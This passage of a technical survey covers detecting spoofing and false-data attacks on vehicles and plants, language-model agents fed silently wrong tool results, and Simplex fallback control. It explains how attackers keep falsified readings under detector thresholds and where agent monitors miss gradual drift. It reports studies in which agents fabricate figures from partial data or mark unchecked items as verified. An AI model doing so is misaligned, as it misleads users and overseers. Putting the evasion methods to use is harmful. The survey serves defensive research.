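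This example works only if the attack begins when the filter does, because a change of sign partway through would cause a jump. Most attackers will leave some trace, and Bai and Gupta prove an upper bound on the error that rises with the size of the trace an attacker is willing to leave. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) considers attacks on an agent's commands and measures the trace as the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step between the readings with and without the attack, which doesn't depend on the detector. If this divergence is zero, no detector can do better than guessing.

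This is the same kind of quantity as the D in the formula for CUSUM's delay, log γ / D. For a constant shift, D is proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift makes the shortest achievable delay about four times as long. If the harm builds up in proportion to the shift, an attacker who halves the shift does half as much harm per step for about four times as long, and so about twice as much in total before even the fastest detector raises an alarm.

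### A slow drag on the cart

Suppose false satellite signals move the cart's reported position back by 0.1 m every second. That shifts the position residual by 0.14 standard deviations, well below CUSUM's allowance of 0.5. After ten minutes, the reported position is wrong by 60 m.

Other checks on the same two sensors respond more strongly:

| Check | Effect of the false signals | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
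| Position relation | 0.1 m every second | 0.71 m |
| Kalman filter's innovation | Settles at 0.55 m | 0.55 m |
| Uncorrected prediction from the wheel sensor | 60 m after ten minutes | 2.5 m after ten minutes |

A CUSUM on the innovations would probably raise an alarm within half a minute. An attacker who knew this could slow the drag to just under 0.05 m/s, which still adds up to nearly 30 m in ten minutes. Comparison with the uncorrected prediction would reveal even this slower drag.

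The 2.5 m figure holds only if the wheel sensor's errors average out. If wear has reduced the tyres' radius by 1%, the wheels turn faster for the same speed, and at 10 m/s the sensor reads 0.1 m/s too high. This gives the same residual as the false signals. Engineers who don't want an alarm for every worn tyre have to tolerate a discrepancy of that size, so an attacker can falsify the signals by up to that amount without triggering the alarm.

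An absolute reference solves this problem because its error doesn't build up. Suppose the cart passes a mapped post once a minute, where its camera measures the cart's position to within 0.5 m. The difference between the camera's and the receiver's positions normally has a standard deviation of 0.71 m. The false signals could cause an error of up to 6 m by the first post, which is more than eight standard deviations. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to keep the error below about 2 m at every post. Dragging the position out and back at 0.1 m/s between posts could add another 3 m, so the worst error is about 5 m instead of 60 m.

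This holds only if the map is right and the attacker can't move the posts. The reference may also drift, as position estimates from cameras often do. Park and Yoo calculate what that costs. If the reference can drift at a rate γ, the detector has to tolerate a difference of γT by the end of a run of length T. In the worst case, the reference drifts in the same direction as the false position and hides another γT. An attack that starts at time t₀ and moves the position at a rate v is therefore detectable only if v(T − t₀) is more than 2γT, or

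v > 2γ / (1 − t₀/T)

For attacks that began a quarter of the way through the run, the formula gives a slowest detectable rate of 2.67γ. In simulation, the rate was 2.66γ plus 1.3 cm/s for noise. With a reference that drifts at 1 cm/s, an attacker can move the position at almost 4 cm/s, or 2.4 m a minute, without an alarm.

### Measuring the harm an undetected attacker can do

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) compare detectors in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. They plot the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause against the average time between false alarms. A detector is better if it allows a smaller deviation at the same false alarm rate.

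Tests with memory do better on this measure. If a test checks each step separately, an attacker can keep the residual just under the threshold indefinitely. With CUSUM, the attacker can use up the threshold h only once, and after that the residual cannot exceed the allowance k at each step. For the cart, a single-step limit of 3.9 standard deviations and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 8 have nearly the same false alarm rate if the noise is independent. In ten minutes, an attacker with complete control of the receiver's output could move the reported position by about 1,670 m under the single-step limit, but by only about 220 m under CUSUM. That error is still large, so the cart also needs the posts.

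Urbina and colleagues tested the idea on a room-sized water treatment plant. One tank's controller closes the inlet when the water reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so a hidden error of 0.3 m is enough to spill water. They ran 20 attacks that stayed below the alarm threshold, each lasting about 40 minutes. The single-step test prevented an overflow only with thresholds so low that false alarms were frequent. CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes, but that figure is very rough because it comes from only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

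A more accurate model also delayed the attackers longer. In another stage of the plant, they tried to lower the water's pH below 5, which is acidic enough to damage the plant's filters. This took more than five minutes against the most detailed of three models and less than three minutes against the other two. None of the models could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely. In an earlier trial, the simplest model had detected every attack the researchers launched, because none of those attacks was designed to evade it.

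### What each defence assumes

**Independent physical channels** reveal deception only if the attacker can't falsify them all consistently. A wheel sensor and a satellite receiver meet this condition, but two satellite receivers don't, because one transmitter can deceive both. Some checks look independent but share a source with the reading they are meant to check. Ships broadcast their positions to each other by radio, but those positions come from satellite navigation too, just as the radar altitude given to flight 610 came from the aircraft itself.

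**Attack-tolerant estimation** chooses the state that explains the readings with the fewest corrupted sensors. Suppose five sensors give the cart's position as 100, 100, 100, 105 and 105 m. Two sensors must be corrupted if the cart is at 100 m, and three if it is at 105 m, so the estimate is 100 m. If there were only four sensors, split evenly between the two positions, the agent couldn't choose. In general, to tolerate s corrupted sensors, the agent must still be able to work out the state after losing any 2s of its sensors. Khazraei and Pajic (2020), in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, explain that the error then stays bounded, but that such methods work only when fewer than half the sensors are corrupted, at best. An attacker inside the network that carries the readings may control all of them. Khazraei and Pajic prove that the undetected error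 can then be unlimited, even in some systems that settle down by themselves.

**Authentication** attaches a code to each message, which the sender computes from the message and a secret key. An attacker without the key can't alter the message unnoticed. Checking every message takes computing power and bandwidth that small controllers may not have. Khazraei and Pajic show that for some detectors, authenticating certain sensors once in every fixed interval is enough to keep the error bounded, though the bound may be large. Authentication also protects only the link it covers. A receiver that picks up false satellite signals will compute a false position and send it with a valid code. To prevent that, the satellites have to authenticate their own signals, as Europe's Galileo satellites now do for their navigation data. Even then, an attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late,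 which makes the satellites seem farther away.

**Watermarking by action** adds small random changes to the agent's commands and checks that the readings respond. It works like the braking test described earlier, but runs all the time and hardly disturbs the task. Suppose an attacker replays a recording of the wheel sensor from a stretch of steady driving. The recording matches the cart's commands as long as the cart drives steadily. To detect this, the cart changes its speed by +0.2 or −0.2 m/s at random each second and reverses each change a second later. It multiplies each new change by the change in measured wheel speed that follows. The product averages 0.2² = 0.04 if the readings are genuine and zero if they are recorded, even if the recording contains old random changes. After a minute, the genuine average is about five standard deviations above what a recording would give.

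Watermarking works only if the attacker doesn't know the random changes in advance and can't see them in time to imitate the response. It would also expose the reversed readings in Bai and Gupta's example, because the response would have the wrong sign. But it can't detect a false offset added to a genuine reading, such as the slow drag on the cart, because the reading still contains the response. The system therefore still needs an absolute reference alongside watermarking.

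### Satellite navigation

Civilian GPS signals are weak and usually carry no authentication, and spoofing them has become common near conflict zones. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reported spoofing incidents rose 193% from 2023 to 2025, and reported jamming rose 67%. Jamming drowns out the signals, and crews usually notice it at once. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that spoofing gives a false position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit, and advises crews to check their position against ground radio beacons, inertial navigation, landmarks and air traffic control.

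Crew reports include only interference that someone noticed and wrote down. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) counts 0.77 reported events per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024. Aircraft automatically recorded 39.9 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The two datasets cover different flights, and not every loss is due to interference, but the gap suggests that most events go unreported. The automatic data don't yet identify spoofing separately.

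The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) listed more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation, affecting several hundred vessels, in 24 hours around the Strait of Hormuz on 11 March 2026, during the war with Iran. By early May, JMIC described the interference as sporadic and below its March level.

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched for spoofing in the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast between November 2024 and February 2025. A Kalman filter predicted each ship's next position, and their software flagged residuals above 5 km, speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. It then looked for places where many ships showed such errors at the same time. A spoofer affects every ship in range, so simultaneous errors help distinguish spoofing from a broken transmitter on one ship. They found 31 hotspots, at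 least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground four months later after its position was falsified and was stuck for more than five weeks.

A survey with a 5 km threshold detects only crude spoofing. A false position that moves away from the true one at walking pace produces tiny residuals, because the filter follows it. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes the same problem on drones, where residual detectors respond well to sudden jumps but take a long time to detect slow drift.

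Recent tests on drones focus on these slow attacks, though mostly in simulation. In Park and Yoo's tests, the autopilot's built-in check did not raise an alarm while false signals shifted the position at 2 to 20 cm/s. A monitor that used the history of the Kalman filter's innovations caught all 20 attacks at each speed tested, with a false alarm in one of ten normal runs. Detecting an attack doesn't reveal the drones' true positions, so Park and Yoo gave some drones a trusted reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, and measured the distances between drones. They recovered the positions of the others to a median error of 0.39 m while the false signals were off by about 10 m. The references must not fail together, because errors shared by several of them cut detection from 100% to 17% in one test.

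A swarm of drones can also detect spoofing because a spoofer's transmitter is much closer than a satellite, so its signals reach each drone slightly differently. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) reports simulations in which this evidence grew with the fourth power of the swarm's width and fell with the square of the distance to the transmitter. A swarm 300 m across had about 123 times as much evidence as one 90 m across. A small swarm may therefore fail to detect a distant spoofer.

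### Attacks on learned detectors

The limits above also apply to learned detectors. If the false readings have exactly the same distribution as genuine ones, a neural network can't detect them any better than a Kalman filter can, however much data engineers train it on. A learned world model also tends to have larger errors than good equations, and an attacker can hide false readings within those errors, just as within the allowance for worn tyres.

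Small, carefully chosen changes to a neural network's input can greatly change its output. Ye and Tang (2025), in *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems*, raise this as an objection to using neural networks to detect attacks on chemical plants. They add that one such detector needs a lot of labelled data and seems unlikely to recognise new kinds of attack.

There is some evidence that learned signals help against slow spoofing. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) monitored drones trained with reinforcement learning. They looked for sudden changes in the pattern of estimates from the agent's critic, the part that predicts how much reward the agent can still expect. This detected slow spoofing more accurately than conventional spoofing detectors and the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM. But the attacks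 were designed to evade conventional checks on the satellite signal, and an attacker who knew about the new monitor could look for a path that keeps the critic's estimates steady.

To find out how much protection a learned detector gives, researchers would have to optimise an attack against that detector and measure the harm, as Urbina and colleagues did at the water plant. An AUROC of 0.96 on random faults does not show how much harm such an attack could do.

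## Language-model agents whose tools return wrong results

A language model can act as an agent by calling tools, such as a database query, a web search or a banking service. The model reads each result as text before choosing its next call. The tools are this agent's sensor channel, and its world model is whatever the language model expects a tool to return. The agent rarely writes that expectation down before it sees the result, so it usually has no explicit residual to compare with a threshold and can use a wrong number in its next step without checking it.

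Tools often return wrong results without an error message. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases. Eleven of them reported success for at least one faulty request. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 records when the correct number was 4,225.

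### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice a faulty result. The study used 24 multi-step tasks in which an agent operates simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account or a travel booking system. Software between the agent and the services introduced one of four faults, once per run:

- **Timeout.** The call fails with a timeout error.
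- **Missing tool.** The agent gets a message that the tool is unavailable.
- **Renamed parameter.** The call fails with an unknown-argument error.
- **Silent corruption.** The call succeeds but the result is wrong. For example, a number is off by 20% to 60%, or a list lacks one item.

Kraishan tested three pairs of models. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies, and an ordinary model from the same family. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Of the 1,920 trials, 1,694 counted, because in the rest the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Another language model read what each agent wrote after the call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's on 86% of a sample of 92 trials.

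| Tool result | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| All explicit errors | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The 58.8% detection rate overstates how well the agents recognized wrong results, because they also objected to more than a quarter of correct ones. A detector with these two rates has an AUROC of about 0.66. But some misses may have been unavoidable, since a number that is 30% too high may not contradict anything else the agent has seen.

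Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the services ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, because language models choose their words partly at random. A missing tool cut the match rate to 39.9%, while the other three faults, including silent corruption, left it at 59% to 60%, within normal variation. Silent corruption changed what the agent read but left the services intact, so an agent could pass this test and still give the user a wrong figure.

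Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the final answers from 2,100 completed runs with faults, in which four agents used real files and databases. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues also changed what the tool returned while keeping the fault at the same point in the run, to separate the effect of the content from that of the fault's position. Partial data led to fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% when the tool returned a message that the data was unavailable.

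None of Kraishan's six models was among the strongest of late 2026. Newer models handle explicit errors well, but handling them is too easy to distinguish newer models from older ones. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and the much older GPT-4o both scored perfectly in every run of two tasks that required retrying after an error message.

### Whether reasoning or a warning helps

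In Kraishan's study, reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Recovery rates did not differ reliably between the two groups. The gap in noticing was clearest for Qwen3, and three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. A reasoning model may also notice a problem while thinking but not mention it in its reply, which would count as a miss.

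Kaynar and colleagues found that fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs when they made the agents act without first reasoning in text. This is compatible with Kraishan's result, because Kraishan's ordinary models could also write out their thoughts. A little reasoning may prevent some mistakes even if a long thinking phase adds nothing further.

The evidence on warnings is also mixed. Kraishan told one pair of models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, and their detection rate for corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. But Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found that a more detailed warning helped all nine models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

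Their benchmark has 400 tasks, each of which they ran without faults and with four kinds of fault. The faults are either explicit errors or wrong results, and either go away after one call or persist. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another tool, or stops when the task has become impossible. With the warning, the average recovery rates were:

| Fault | First call only | Every call |
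|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result | 28% | 18% |

The warning had the largest effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a tool gave one wrong result, Gemini completed 6.75% of tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved only from 6.25% to 7.5%.

Two differences from Kraishan's test may explain why this warning worked. The warning listed what to check, such as missing fields and unreasonable values, and told the agent to stop and report if it could not complete a step. The wrong results were also often absurd, such as a negative number of items in stock. A warning can make an agent look for absurd values, but it doesn't help the agent tell whether a reasonable-looking value is wrong. Kaynar and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Telling agents never to invent data reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when file access was refused, but left it at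 about 40% when the data was incomplete.

Increasing model size may not solve the problem quickly. Among the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

Agents sometimes express doubt about a tool's result and use it anyway. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that 14 models adopted corrupted web search results 68% of the time on average. Some models expressed doubt about the result in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer, before giving the user the corrupted version.

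Agents can also disregard contradictory evidence during long tasks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. In 68 of them, something in the run contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19. In one case, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

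These figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample excluded successful runs, and an agent that used the evidence well would often have succeeded. A language model did the annotation, and no human has yet checked a sample of its records.

An agent that notices a contradiction still has to correct its notes and plans. Suppose an agent misreads a web page, notes that a shop opens on Sundays, and plans a delivery route around it. Later, another page gives the shop's hours as Monday to Saturday. The agent has to recognise that the new page contradicts its note, find out which is right, and, if the note is wrong, delete it and redo every part of the route that depended on it. This is much easier if each note records its source and which of the agent's decisions depend on it.

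In 34 of the failed runs, agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the mistaken belief. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief, so the same problem returned in another form. Going back to an earlier point would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it even after going back.

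Wang and colleagues judge that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 runs. This is an upper estimate because they didn't rerun the tasks with a reviewer. A high success rate also doesn't guarantee good recovery from mistakes. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) tested eleven models that operate a computer through its screen, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest reported recovery score.

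### Checking a balance against its transactions

Analytic redundancy, which checks a sensor against a value computed from other sources, can give a software agent the residual it lacks. For a bank account, the relation is

opening balance + sum of transactions − closing balance = 0

Suppose the opening balance is $1,200.00 and the transactions are +$450.00, −$89.50, −$310.00 and −$60.25. The closing balance should be $1,190.25. If the balance tool returns $1,500.25, the residual is −$310.00. Unlike a position sensor, a ledger has no noise, so a residual of even one cent means something is wrong. The agent doesn't need CUSUM or any other statistical test.

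The residual exactly matches one payment, which suggests that the balance doesn't yet include it. But the bank may instead have cancelled the payment without removing it from the list. To find out which, the agent needs a third source, such as the payment's status.

The same check catches incomplete data. If the balance is correct but the tool returns only the first three transactions, the residual is +$60.25. Without the closing balance, the three transactions would look like a complete list.

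Some errors still leave the residual at zero. This happens if the opening and closing balances are both $100 too high, or if the bank's software calculates the closing balance from the same incomplete transaction list. A new transaction that arrives between the two calls can also cause a false alarm, so the agent should repeat both calls before concluding that anything is wrong.

Dip and colleagues built a similar check for databases that count records. Suppose a catalogue has 160 tumour samples, of which 120 passed quality control and 40 did not. When an agent requests the number that passed, the harness, which is the software that runs the agent's tool calls, also requests the number that did not pass and the total. A working database returns 120, 40 and 160, and the first two add up to the third. A database that doesn't apply the quality filter returns 160 all three times, so the first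 two add up to 320 instead of 160.

They tested what should happen when this check fails. The database returned only a count, so nothing in a single answer could reveal the fault. The table shows the share of faulted runs that ended with a wrong count:

| Response to a failed check | Seven open models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
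| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The GPT-5.6 models are the newest in these studies of silent faults. Only Sol responded well to a plain warning, so a developer can't assume that an agent will act on a correct alarm. Asking the GPT-5.6 models to run the check themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5%, but it also lowered their accuracy with a working database from 92% to 20%, probably because they mostly refused to answer.

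Withholding the count prevents a wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one. With the open models, 96% of faulted runs ended without a count. The check also misses any fault that keeps the sums consistent, such as a filter for "tumour" that also matches "tumour-adjacent". On six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues added later, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

Agents did better on nine real databases, where their instructions contained a wrong filter name. The harness rejected any name missing from the database's published list, which let many agents find the right one. For the open models, correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%.

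### Monitors outside the agent

Exact relations exist only for some tools, so other researchers monitor the agent's behaviour as a whole. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, describes a monitor that learns from healthy runs what the next step should look like:

1. It records each step as a list of numbers that describe the text, the model's certainty about its words, and the action, including any delay or error.
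2. An echo-state network predicts the next list. This is a recurrent neural network with fixed random connections, in which only the output layer learns, so training takes under two seconds.
3. CUSUM adds up unusually large prediction errors. The alarm threshold comes from the highest totals in healthy runs.

Further measurements cover the content and form of tool results, such as whether the text relates to the query and whether the data is well formed. Adding them raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

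Dubey also wrote fixed checks that need no training. One recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results it received, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. On the same runs, they did better than the learned monitor:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 healthy runs |
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
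| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which makes the checks look better than they are. But on 120 new runs, the two checks together still caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

Recomputing a total from a tool's results checks only the agent's arithmetic. If the tool returns half the rows and the agent adds them correctly, the check passes. Kaynar and colleagues had this problem with their monitor, which compares answers with tool results and uses a stronger language model to supervise the agent. It reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the tool returned partial data.

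Dubey's learned monitor can't detect a plausible wrong number either, and it has other weaknesses:

- **Changing the model.** After calibration on runs by Qwen2.5, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.53 on Llama 3.1 and raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama raised the AUROC to 0.89.
- **Short runs.** CUSUM needs time to build up evidence. On an outside benchmark where most failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures.
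- **Gradual drift.** If an agent moves away from its goal slowly enough, each step looks normal given the one before.

All of Dubey's own runs used small or older models, so the monitor's accuracy on the strongest agents of late 2026 is unknown.

When a fixed check failed, Dubey sent the agent back to its last information-gathering step and told it which check had failed. This corrected 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. Retrying didn't help when the tool was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result.

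## Acting safely after the alarm

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a robot must always choose an action, even when a monitor has flagged its perception as unreliable. A drone that stops sending commands to its motors falls out of the sky. They argue that engineers should judge a perception error by its effect on the whole system. A delivery drone that misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar species is in less danger than one that misses a nearby tree. The response to an alarm can also create a new hazard, for example if the drone lands on a busy road because its camera has failed.

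The table lists the main responses, from mild to drastic:

| Response | What it needs in order to be safe |
|---|---|
| Ignore the faulty sensor | Correct isolation, and enough good sensors for the task |
| Run on predictions | Accurate dynamics, a good starting estimate and a time limit |
| Switch to a simple controller | A state from which that controller can still recover, and sensors it can trust |
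| Stop | Room to stop, and a place where standing still is safe |
| Hand over to a person | Enough time, accurate information and a person who is free |

### Ignoring a faulty sensor

An agent with several sensors can often carry on without one of them. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, let the agent's world model choose which sensors to use. The agent looks for the set that causes the least surprise, meaning the set that moves the model's belief least from its prediction. With seven sensors there are 127 possible sets, so the agent takes a shortcut that needs only about 14 evaluations of the model:

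1. It computes the surprise from each sensor alone.
2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. It removes them in that order, one at a time, and computes the surprise from the rest.
4. It acts on whichever of these beliefs had the lowest surprise.

A missing sensor is surprising too, so the researchers blanked out random sensors during training to make the model used to gaps.

They tested the method in two simulators. In Safety Gymnasium, robots with three camera views had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding obstacles. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a car with seven inputs had to handle a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road while up to five inputs failed. The faults included random noise, glare, jitter and late images, and the agent was not told which sensors were affected. The new method generally scored highest in both simulators. In CARLA, the ordinary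 agent's scores often fell to zero or below as more inputs failed. Late images were the hardest fault, and scores fell almost steadily as the lag grew.

At least one sensor kept working properly in every test. The CARLA results also depend on unusually helpful inputs. Several of the seven inputs are top-down maps that the simulator draws from its own records. A real car has no such view, and an agent that still receives even one complete map may have nearly everything it needs.

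A more basic limitation is that the method judges the sensors by the world model, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the cart has a radar and drives onto ice, where its wheels turn at 10 m/s but it moves at 8 m/s. The model predicts 10 m/s, which matches the wheel sensor. The satellite receiver and the radar both show 8 m/s, so the agent would discard them as surprising even though they are right about the cart's speed. Choosing the least surprising sensors is therefore safe only if the agent has reason to believe that its sensing has changed and the dynamics have not.

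### Running on predictions

An agent with only one sensor can reject a bad reading and act on the state its model predicts. In Zollicoffer and colleagues' version, the model reconstructs each image without using its history. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent tries to clean the image and checks it again. If the cleaned image also fails, the agent ignores it and acts on its prediction. When an acceptable image arrives, the agent resets its history to match what it now sees.

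On CARLA's four-lane road, this method scored highest with every kind of corruption. Raising the share of corrupted images did more harm than corrupting each image more severely, probably because the agent then has to go longer without information.

An agent's performance can depend heavily on its rule for rejecting images. The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* compares two such rules with three quarters of the images corrupted. A classifier trained to recognise random noise led to an average score of 572 with that noise but −578 with glare. Rejecting images by surprise led to averages of 242 with the noise and 100 with glare, so it was much safer on the fault the classifier had not been trained to recognise, despite doing worse on the noise.

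Predictions get worse with time because each one starts from the last. Suppose every prediction adds a new error of up to ε, and the dynamics multiply the existing error by L at each step. After n steps, the error can be as large as

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.1 m, the limits are:

| Dynamics | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Errors shrink (L = 0.8) | 0.4 m | 0.5 m |
| Errors persist (L = 1) | 1 m | 3 m |
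| Errors grow (L = 1.2) | 2.6 m | 118 m |

A vehicle's position usually belongs in the middle row, since nothing corrects a position error. Balancing machines belong in the last row, because a small tilt leads to a larger one. Errors in acceleration are worse than the middle row suggests. If the cart loses both sensors on a 0.5% slope that isn't in its model, gravity changes its speed by 0.05 m/s every second, so its predicted position is wrong by 2.5 m after ten seconds and by almost 90 m after a minute.

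The starting estimate may also be wrong, because the agent kept using the bad readings until the alarm. Suppose false satellite signals shift the cart's reported position back by another 3 m every second, and the alarm comes after four seconds. By then the reported position is off by 12 m and the Kalman filter's estimate is off by 4.5 m. Predicting from that estimate would carry the 4.5 m error forward. The cart should instead go back to an estimate from before the fault and replay its wheel readings from there. The GLR test helps because it estimates when the fault began.

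Even a perfect dynamics model can't predict that a pedestrian will step onto the track while the camera is out. The agent should therefore set a limit in advance on how long it will act without camera input, based on how much error its surroundings allow and how soon something new could enter its path.

### The Simplex architecture

If neither the sensors nor the predictions are good enough for the normal policy, the agent can switch to a fallback policy. Engineers have a standard design for this called the Simplex architecture, which *S3A* (2012) sums up as "using simplicity to control complexity". Early uses included remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. It has three parts: an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. At every step:

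1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out which states that action could lead to.
3. If the simple controller could keep the system safe from all of those states, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately.
5. Once the system is safe and stable again, the decision module can give control back, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

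The switch to the simple controller has to happen while recovery is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't crashed yet but which no controller can stop in time. A state is recoverable only if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on.

Suppose the cart is heading for a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop. If the decision module checks once a second, the cart travels 10 m between checks, so it has to brake at the first check where the wall is less than 22.5 m away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for this, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the most that the state can change in one step.

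The US Air Force uses a similar system to protect F-16 pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did this without determining why the aircraft was diving. Simplex likewise works without determining why a learned policy chose its actions, because the decision module checks only where the actions lead.

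It can be difficult to calculate which states a complex machine can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) get around this problem with a design that replaces advance verification of the simple controller with checks during operation. They used this design to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s flown by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

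*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee also requires the simple controller and the decision module to run correctly in every cycle, so an operating system crash could disable both. Some versions run them on a separate chip for this reason.

The Simplex architecture's greatest weakness for an agent with faulty perception is that the decision module also needs an accurate estimate of the state. If the cart's position is wrong by 20 m, the module may calculate that the wall is 30 m away when it is 10 m away. A false reading can also make a protective system act when it shouldn't, as MCAS did on flight 610. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the architecture to faults in how autonomous vehicles detect obstacles.

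### Whether the alarm comes in time

A detector's delay is acceptable only if the agent is still in a recoverable state when the alarm comes. For a cart that needs to stop, the clear track ahead when the fault begins must be at least

v τ + v² / (2b)

where v is its speed, τ is the time from the start of the fault until braking begins, and b is the braking rate. With a four-second delay at 10 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², the cart travels 40 m before it starts to brake and another 12.5 m while braking, so it needs 52.5 m. More than three quarters of that distance comes from the delay, so better brakes would help much less than a faster detector.

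Four seconds was CUSUM's average delay for a residual of 2 m per second, and an average is not a safe basis for this calculation. With the same settings and independent noise, the alarm can take longer than four seconds up to about a quarter of the time. It takes longer than seven seconds at most about once in a thousand faults. The table shows how much track the cart needs in different conditions:

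| Speed | 4 s delay, dry track | 7 s delay, dry track | 7 s delay, ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 52.5 m | 82.5 m | 120 m |
| 5 m/s | 23 m | 38 m | 47.5 m |

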